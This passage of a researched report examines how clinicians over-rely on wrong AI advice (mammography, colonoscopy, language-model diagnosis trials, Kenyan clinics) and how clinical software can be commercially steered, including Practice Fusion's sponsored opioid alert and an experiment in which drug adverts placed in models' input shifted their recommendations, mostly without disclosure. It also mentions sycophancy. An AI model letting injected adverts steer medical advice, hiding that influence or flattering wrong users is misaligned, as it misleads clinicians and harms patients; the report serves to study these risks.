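The experts judged half of the images under a time limit, which directly tested the effect of time pressure, on which there is little evidence. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements no more often under the limit, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts relied more heavily on the AI. A hospital that counted only how often its staff followed wrong estimates would miss this effect. Access to the AI still offset some of the accuracy the experts lost under time pressure.

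Experts relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so confidence in an AI-assisted answer is a poor sign that someone has checked it.

Research teams do not use the terms "automation bias" and "anchoring" consistently. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Pesapane in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggested grades by one step. When the AI's grade appeared first, the radiologists followed the wrong grade in 36.1% of the altered cases. When it appeared after their first reading, they changed a correct answer towards the wrong grade in 33.9%. Pesapane's team called these changes anchoring, whereas Rosbach and colleagues would count a correct answer overturned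 by the AI as automation bias. Anyone comparing published rates has to check what each team counted and out of which cases.

The study by Pesapane's team used one-step errors, which are hard to spot, so it is a fairer test than a study with absurd suggestions. But it had only two radiologists at each level of experience, and half of its cases were cancers.

### Why a misleading tool can still find more cancers

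The effect of a tool on patients depends on how often it misleads readers as well as how badly. The NHS readers lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers their AI missed. If an AI with the same effect missed one cancer in ten, this loss would lower sensitivity across all cancers by 3.2 points, and a gain of about 3.6 points on the other nine-tenths would offset it. In the NHS readers' test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. At that rate, the overall loss would be 11.2 points, and readers would need to gain about 17 points on the cancers the AI marked to offset it.

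Such gains are plausible because correct marks draw readers' attention to lesions. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on areas that contained real lesions and were more accurate overall. Pesapane mentions another study, published a week after the one on NHS readers, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Less experienced readers may therefore benefit most from a good tool, though they may also be harmed most by its errors.

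The best evidence on the overall balance comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI marked suspicious areas and sent mammograms it rated low risk to one radiologist and those it rated high risk to two. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

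If radiologists had missed many cancers because the AI didn't flag them, some of those cancers should have appeared later as interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial's criterion for success was that AI not raise the rate by more than 20%. Allowing for chance, the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the AI group met the criterion.

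This is reassuring because the AI's mistakes could have harmed detection in two ways. When the AI wrongly rated a cancer as low risk, only one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two, and that radiologist saw no mark from the AI. The radiologists may still have missed more of these cancers than they would have without the AI, since the trial measured only the total. According to Sánchez, the AI group also needed 44% less reading work. A hospital that already uses one radiologist per mammogram would not save work in the same way and cannot assume the same gain in sensitivity.

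The higher sensitivity also does not show how much women benefited. Sánchez reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, or about 74 more cancers among some 53,000 women. Interval cancers fell by only about 11, which could be chance, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or such overdiagnosis.

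MASAI also tested one AI system in one national programme. This matters because, as Pesapane recalls, hospitals across the United States adopted computer-aided detection, older software that marked mammograms, and years later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the assumed benefit.

### Colonoscopy with the AI on and off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected adenomas on the live video. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

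Sánchez reports two randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. The gains look smaller in everyday practice. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. A randomised trial in German private practices, covered in ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026), found similar detection with and without AI.

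Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly use AI perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors continued to do some examinations without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

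The researchers suggest that doctors who had got used to the software became less motivated, focused and responsible when it was off. This seems more likely than a loss of knowledge, because the doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Careful inspection takes time, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they mostly look for adenomas.

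A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes, and at least one large change happened midway through this study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age, sex and symptoms left the result almost unchanged, but the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

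The size of the fall also varied widely between centres. The rate fell by about 12 percentage points at the centre where it had started highest, at 39.7%. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three, and the researchers accept that this could explain the largest falls. It explains less well why the rate fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

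In the same three months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations they did with AI. This rate is slightly higher than without AI, but lower than before they ever used it. Doctors may have become less attentive, with the AI making up for only part of the loss, or the patients in those months may have had fewer adenomas.

Budzyń and colleagues conclude from these figures that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. Most trials compare examinations with AI to examinations without it by doctors who also use AI, and using it may make those doctors worse without it. In the US veterans study, however, the comparison hospitals had no AI devices, and detection still improved more at the hospitals that had them. Exaggeration may therefore explain some of the benefit, but not all of it.

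Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023 with AI in half of its examination rooms. In contrast to the Polish results, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. The journal accepted this paper before the Polish results appeared, so it was not written as a reply to them. Three years of follow-up are more informative than three months about whether a loss lasts, but these results come from a single hospital.

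*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. This harm would be serious, and the usual detection rate would not reveal it because a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one. However, an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small adenoma, and the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random. Although the researchers had matched the two groups, the rooms without AI may still have received sicker patients.

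Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in a random order. Such trials should include trainees, because all the Polish doctors were experienced and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices. Calafiore quotes an editorial warning that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes the software away.

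## What wrong language-model advice does to doctors' decisions

The first well-known trial of a language model as a diagnostic aid found that doctors gained little from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six vignettes. Half could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone reached a median of 92%.

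One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use a chatbot. A later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained all its participants before randomly giving half of them access to a model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. Both groups were trained, so the gap shows the effect of access to the model, not the training. The model alone still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it.

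Goh's result now looks dated. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises two later randomised trials in which doctors with a model did better than doctors with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial. None of these trials included deliberate errors to measure what happens when the model is wrong.

### Trained doctors and seeded errors

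*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

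| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the loss on the three with errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, the loss among those who read the wrong advice was closer to 40 points. This figure is rough because the doctors chose for themselves whether to consult the model.

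The course did not make the doctors immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

Qazi's trial also had no group working without AI. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry uses the gap in scores between the two groups as the measure of automation bias. That measure is open to Zwaan and colleagues' objection that wrong information harms reasoning whoever supplies it. The other Pakistani trial allows a crude comparison, because its unaided doctors averaged 42.6%, far below the 73.3% averaged by the doctors in Qazi's trial whose model was wrong half the time. The two trials are not directly comparable, since doctors with an unaltered model also scored much lower in the other trial (71.4%) than in Qazi's (84.9%). Even so, the 14-point loss is not evidence that the doctors in Qazi's trial would have done better without the model.

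A follow-up trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, went on to test a remedy.

### Separating the model's errors from the doctor's own

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors made the same mistakes as a model whose advice they could not see. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. A diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model followed every conversation and produced suggestions. It showed them to the doctor in 140 consultations and hid them in the other 120.

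The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it. In 29 of those (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. This rate overstates the suggestion's influence, because doctors made the same mistake in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where the wrong suggestion was hidden from them. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37). This suggests over-reliance, but the study was too small to confirm it.

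Overall, the assistant helped doctors find the correct diagnosis. They could submit up to three diagnoses per patient. After adjustment, these included the correct one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

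The benefit came almost entirely from difficult cases. Accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 in the easiest. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact of ranking cases by how often the unassisted doctors had solved them. A case on which those doctors happened to do badly counted as hard and had plenty of room to improve, while accuracy on a case they all solved could only fall. If the fall on easy cases is real, it matters for general practice, where most cases are easier than those in this study.

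### Wrong answers with a supporting source

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers to clinical questions before and after they saw a language model's answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was initially right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time and abandoned it about a third of the time. When the doctor was initially wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched 64.3% of the time. The doctors were therefore about as likely to abandon a right answer after wrong advice as to keep a wrong answer after correct advice.

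Citations changed this balance dramatically. Three physicians rated whether the model's answers had citations that supported them.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Doctors seem to have used the citation to decide whether to believe the answer. This is reasonable, and it made them much better at accepting good advice. But it fails when the source supports an answer that is wrong for the question. For example, an answer based on a guideline for most adults might be wrong for a patient with kidney failure. A doctor who opens the source will find the sentence the model relied on and may stop checking there.

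The researchers did not assign citations at random, so the wrong answers with citations may also have been more plausible in other ways. The figures for wrong advice are also imprecise. The confidence interval around the overall 64.6% runs from 51% to 78%, and splitting those cases by citation leaves fewer in each group.

### Doctors who saw the results of their decisions

In all these experiments, the doctors did not learn how the patient fared after their decision. In practice they would see at least some outcomes, and might lose trust in a tool that kept being wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, with 223 physicians in two experiments. The AI was a set of labels, not a language model.

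Each physician treated a series of 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to how patients responded. In the first experiment, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

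| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Drug works: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Drug useless: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Drug useless: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

Following the labels at first was sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the patients. Their mistake was to still believe the labels after 60 results. Their own choices probably helped hide the error. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with the "high" label, of whom about 19 recovered, and about 17 with the "low" label, of whom about 12 recovered. The recovery rate was the same, but someone who remembered the number of recoveries rather than the rate would have thought the AI was right.

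In the second experiment, the average physician left 19 patients labelled "low" untreated, and about 13 of them recovered anyway, which should have cast doubt on the drug's effectiveness. The AI's labels account for the 20-point gap between the two ratings, but not necessarily for both being far above zero, because people often overrate a useless treatment when most patients get better without it.

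Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable, or who had a more positive attitude towards AI in general, did not follow the labels significantly more than others. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels that were not attributed to AI. The effect may therefore come from classification in general, but these two experiments could not test that because they had no group with a human source.

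Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. They recruited people online who said they were doctors, and real patients come with histories and test results that could expose a wrong label. But the task was also easier than practice in one way, because participants received immediate and complete feedback. A doctor who follows wrong advice from a language model may not find out it was wrong for months, or may never find out because the patient goes elsewhere.

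### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Studies that plant errors show how doctors respond to wrong advice, but not how often a tool in routine use gives it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, non-physicians who train for three years and diagnose and prescribe independently. In 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic record that sent anonymized visit notes to GPT-4o and returned advice on diagnosis and treatment.

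For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these visits from July to September 2024. The model's advice followed local guidelines in 99% of visits, but in 115 (7.8%) it included something the reviewers considered harmful. They rated this a major safety concern in 37 cases and a minor one in 78. Unsuitable medicines were the most common problem, followed by failure to mention an important possible diagnosis. In one case the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, which can be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy.

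Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 cases and partly adopted it in 42, so 67 harmful recommendations (58%) reached the final record. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. Over the same visits, clinicians adopted only 22% of the advice that would have reduced a risk in their own notes. In 362 visits, they continued with a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

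A later audit of the major cases suggests that the gap between 58% and 22% arose because clinicians could adopt harmful advice without doing anything, rather than because they were drawn to it. Many of the cases were matters of judgement, and in most of them the model had left something out or endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then left the plan unchanged counted as adopting the harmful advice. Helpful advice usually required a change to the plan, which takes effort and perhaps another conversation with the patient. The 58% therefore probably includes errors that the model failed to correct as well as errors that it introduced, and the uncorrected errors would have occurred without it.

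The count is also somewhat uncertain. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major cases. The reviewers worked only from the records, and there was no comparison group of visits without the tool.

A randomised trial in the same clinics has since filled that last gap. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a redesigned version of the tool, which read their notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the tool helped. A clinical officer thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist,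 who confirmed a heart defect.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of the patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a diagnosis missed. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect. Reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. They attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool.

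This makes large net harm unlikely, at least over two weeks, but the trial was too small to detect rare serious harm. The researchers estimate that detecting even modest differences in deaths and admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

The trial also gives the clearest picture of how clinicians responded to individual warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Since only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate, most of these 716 must have been failures to act fully on sound advice, which makes under-reliance by far the more common error in these clinics. But the panel reviewed only red alerts, so this count leaves out mistakes that the tool had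 marked green.

### A chatbot that left no trace in doctors' notes

A Chinese trial seems to contradict the idea that doctors copy what a model gives them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients waiting to see one of 111 specialists at two hospitals. Two-thirds of the patients first described their problem to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report containing a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations after the chatbot alone averaged 3.1 minutes, 28.7% shorter than the 4.4-minute average without it.

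Tao and colleagues then tested whether a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, could identify from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than chance, which they call compelling evidence that the specialists had not directly adopted the model's text.

The study is good evidence that specialists did not paste the report into their notes, but its design made pasting difficult. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which the researchers had arranged to prevent copying, and spent an average of 15 seconds on it. Specialists also left parts of many notes blank. The diagnoses in the report and the note agreed in 67% of cases and openly disagreed in fewer than 6%, and in most of the rest the specialist had not entered a diagnosis.

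The result is weaker evidence about automation bias, which would show only when the chatbot was wrong, because the trial did not analyze those cases separately. The specialists thought the report had influenced them. Of the 111, 72 called it useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of the most valuable features.

The Kenyan trial suggests that where the advice appears affects how it spreads. Clinicians in the trial could transfer the model's suggestions directly into the record.

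### How far the results apply to stronger models

Most of this evidence concerns old models. Goh's trial used GPT-4, and Qazi's trial, both Kenyan studies and the simulated consultations used GPT-4o. Models have improved greatly since then, and Agweyu and colleagues advise treating their results as a benchmark for one moment in time.

The figures for how often the model was wrong, such as the 7.8% of Kenyan visits with harmful advice, are the most out of date. A small study gives some idea of the change. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* compared answers to the same 61 questions from ChatGPT-4o in 2024 and ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. The number of fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57. The other eight answers from 2024 contained clinically important errors. The newer model corrected four of these, and the other four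 were still misleading, although three had improved.

Results about people's responses should stay valid longer than results about models' accuracy, because doctors in late 2026 are about as able to recognise a plausible wrong diagnosis as doctors in 2025 were. In Qazi's trial the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the outcome did not depend on how often GPT-4o made mistakes. The labels in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues did not come from a real model.

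However, that doctor may be less likely to look for it, because a stronger model gives longer runs of good advice. The remaining errors are also likely to be subtle. GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes that any Kenyan clinician could see, such as reading "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. Such mistakes do no harm if they keep readers alert, and better models make fewer of them. Better models may also find real sources for more of their answers, including the wrong ones. Doctors resisted only 35% of wrong answers with a supporting citation. Fluent prose could have a similar effect, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

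None of the experiments above compared how doctors respond to errors from a weaker and a stronger model, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would probably have to be large to cancel the benefit of a more accurate model. Suppose an older model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and doctors follow half of its errors, which makes 50 wrong decisions. A newer model is wrong in 20 cases, and doctors, who now check less, follow 80% of its errors, which makes 16. Patients are still better off with the newer model unless the average wrong decision does more than three times as much harm as before.

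Reviewing real records also takes more work when errors are rarer. If a newer model gave harmful advice in 1% of visits, the Kenyan reviewers would have to read about 11,500 records, instead of 1,469, to find as many harmful recommendations.

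## Manipulation, drug-company money and advertising in clinical software

Nobody stood to profit from the wrong advice in those experiments. Software can also steer clinicians because someone gains from it, and the advice may then look sound. Such steering is harder to judge than an error, because all clinical software influences its users to some extent. Every order form lists one option first, and alerts are meant to change clinicians' decisions.

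### Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

Persuasion by reasons means giving someone facts or arguments that bear on the decision. Doctors often do this. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, describe a "deliberative" style of consultation in which the doctor acts like a friend or teacher and may try to persuade the patient, without coercion, to choose the most suitable treatment. An alert that recommends a lower dose because the patient's kidneys are failing is also persuasion by reasons, and the doctor can check the kidney result.

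A nudge changes how a screen presents the options without removing any of them or making them more expensive. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness in judgement, rather than by giving relevant reasons. Many nudges also exploit a weakness in judgement, so they are hard to distinguish from manipulation.

The order form used after a hip operation might already have a tick beside a drug that prevents blood clots. Few doctors would call this manipulation, although a literal reading of the definition would include it, because the tick works mainly because busy people leave defaults alone. A more useful test is whether the hospital could tell doctors exactly why the tick is there and still expect them to accept it. It could if the reason were that most patients need the drug and people forget to order it, but not if the manufacturer had paid the hospital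 to add the tick, even if the drug were the same.

A red warning light attracts attention before the clinician has read anything. If red reliably marks the most dangerous drug interactions, it is also informative. The colour becomes manipulative if the vendor uses red for a side effect of one drug and yellow for an equally serious side effect of a sponsor's drug.

A sponsored alert is easier to classify as manipulation if nobody discloses the sponsor. Clinicians read alerts in a patient's record as medical advice, so an alert that a drug company paid for and shaped hides its purpose. Naming the sponsor reveals that purpose, but the alert may still present only the facts that favour the product, and a doctor with a patient waiting has little time to look for the others.

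A confident tone is the hardest case to classify as manipulation or error, because nobody may have chosen it. Language models write fluent, confident prose whether they are right or wrong, and readers tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. If manipulation requires intent and nobody chose the tone, a confident wrong answer is only an error. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, is hard to classify for the same reason.

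There is a good argument for requiring intent, because manipulation is an accusation, and without intent it would cover a vendor that made an honest design mistake as well as one that took money. Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, insist that a company's commercial ties are not evidence of its intent, and that being able to configure a tool's answers does not amount to steering. But a company can tune software to increase sales or clicks without anyone deciding to mislead a patient, and the lack of intent does not make the patient any better off. Zohny and colleagues warn of "unintended manipulation" by persuasive models, a phrase that makes sense only if intent is not required. They also cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by quality of life. This ranking imposes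 a value that some patients do not share, whether or not IBM meant to mislead anyone.

A buyer can partly measure from a tool's output whether it pushes choices towards something other than the patient's good, without knowing what its maker intended. Intent matters more for punishment. The US anti-kickback law applies only to people who act knowingly and willfully, but the European ban on manipulative AI can also apply to a system because of its effects.

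### Practice Fusion's pain alert

The best-documented case of manipulation in clinical software is that of Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave doctors its electronic patient record for free. According to the law firm Covington, part of its revenue came from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that would increase sales of their products. The case did not involve a language model.

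The US Department of Justice's January 2020 press release, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, describes allegations that Practice Fusion let drug companies that paid for an alert choose the guidelines behind it, set the criteria for when a doctor would see it and, in some cases, draft its wording.

In the opioid deal, Practice Fusion asked a manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. It said that doctors would prescribe more extended-release opioids, which are strong painkillers that act over many hours, and that the extra sales would make the payment a good investment. The manufacturer's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert.

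The alert encouraged the doctor to assess the patient's pain. If the pain score exceeded a certain level, a drop-down menu listed treatments, including "Opioid Therapy". Covington's summary of the charges says that the two companies added this option without regard to whether extended-release opioids suited the patient's condition, and that the alerts did not follow accepted standards for prescribing opioids. Bloomberg reported in January 2020 that the alert had appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and spring 2019.

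Little of this would have looked odd to a doctor. Assessing pain is good practice, and a menu leaves the doctor free to choose. The alert was manipulative because of why it was created and who shaped it, and doctors could see neither. It counts as manipulation whether or not the definition requires intent.

The settlement does not show how many patients received opioids because of the alert. The Department of Justice says that clinicians wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but they would have written some of these anyway. Finding out how many resulted from the alerts would require comparing these practices with similar ones that did not have them.

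The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly and willfully solicit, receive, offer or pay anything of value in return for business that a federal health programme such as Medicare pays for. The offence depends on the payment and its purpose, so prosecutors did not have to prove that any doctor changed a prescription. They charged Practice Fusion with one count of breaking this law and one of conspiring with the manufacturer to break it. It was the first criminal action against a vendor of electronic health records.

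Practice Fusion admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from the opioid company in exchange for using its software to influence prescribing. It agreed to pay $145 million. Just over $26 million resolved the criminal charges, through a fine of about $25.4 million and the forfeiture of nearly $1 million in proceeds. The other $118.6 million or so settled civil claims over the opioid scheme, thirteen other sponsored-alert arrangements and an accusation that the company had obtained government certification by misrepresenting its software. News reports are therefore wrong to treat the whole sum as the penalty for one opioid alert. The civil claims unrelated to the opioid scheme remain allegations.

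Prosecutors filed the charges with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would not pursue the case as long as the company met their conditions. Practice Fusion had to publish documents about its conduct on a website and pay for an independent organisation to review any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The agreement did not ban sponsored alerts.

The anti-kickback law does not prevent all steering. Selling labelled advertising space is not automatically a kickback. A model may also favour a brand because its training data mentioned that brand more often, without anyone having paid for it.

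### Answer tools funded by advertising

OpenEvidence, the question-answering service for clinicians, is free and earns money from advertising. An article in JAMA contrasts this with subscription tools, according to a blog post by EBSCO. In the post, EBSCO objects to drug adverts that pop up while a doctor waits for an AI-generated answer, and compares them with the sponsored lunches and branded pens that drug companies once gave to doctors. EBSCO has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells DynaMed, a subscription reference tool.

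The objection has some independent support, though. The international committee that sets standards for medical journals advises against selling adverts intended to appear next to editorial content about the same product. A journal can follow this rule by checking its pages before printing. An answer tool writes each page on the spot, so it would have to block an advert automatically whenever the question concerned the advertised drug or a competitor, which is also when the advert is worth most to the drug company.

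The usual defence of adverts is that they pay for free access, and it has some merit. A doctor in a small practice who cannot afford a subscription might otherwise use a general chatbot or look nothing up, and an advert beside an answer need not affect the answer. But Practice Fusion's software was also free to doctors, and if adverts shift prescriptions towards more expensive drugs, patients and insurers pay for the access instead. The case for advertising is much stronger if the company can show that adverts never influence the answers.

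OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US users on its free and cheapest plans. *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's assurances that it labels adverts, keeps them separate from answers, does not let them influence answers and does not give conversations to advertisers. Anyone can see whether an advert is labelled, but finding out whether it influenced an answer requires a test.

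There is little direct evidence so far that health chatbots in public use favour their sponsors. Wójcik and colleagues searched for such evidence and found two relevant studies, neither of which showed systematic steering. In one, language models' answers were less commercially biased than ordinary internet search results. The more worrying results come from experiments in which researchers added the commercial influence themselves.

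### Drug adverts in a model's input

In the main experiment on medicines, Omar and colleagues asked 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to choose one of four drugs for each patient in 33 cases written by physicians (*Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, *The Lancet Digital Health*, November 2026). In half of the comparison, a real drug advert came immediately before the case. The advert was clearly labelled and described the product, but contained no request for the model to recommend it.

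The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advert and 47.6% with it, according to Shryock (2026) in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*. That is a net increase of about one response in eight.

The average combines very different results. Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*, a physician's summary of the paper, gives increases of more than 20 percentage points for Google's three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. These were all February 2026 versions, and newer models have since overtaken them, so a buyer should not rely on the ranking. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. For example,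 two models did so with dapagliflozin for a patient with heart failure.

The adverts mostly shifted the choice between acceptable treatments, and did not clearly increase recommendations for unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This is reassuring about safety, but a test with seeded errors would not detect the shift, because no answer is wrong. Any harm would appear in costs or in a slightly worse match between drug and patient.

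The facts in the adverts came from one manufacturer, and readers would rarely know that. This weakens the argument that the adverts persuaded by reasons, simply by giving the models relevant facts. Models mentioned the advert in only 29.9% of the responses the researchers examined for this, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. When a model chose the advertised drug, its explanation repeated 52.7% of the advert's claims, compared with 19.4% when it chose something else. The models' stated confidence did not change, so a doctor could not have used it to detect the advert's influence.

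The researchers put the advert directly into the text the model read. OpenAI says it keeps adverts out of ChatGPT's answers, so the experiment measured what could happen if such a separation failed, not what ChatGPT's users experience now. The researchers tested no specialised medical tools and did not study whether any doctor or patient acted on the answers.

### Instructions to favour a sponsor

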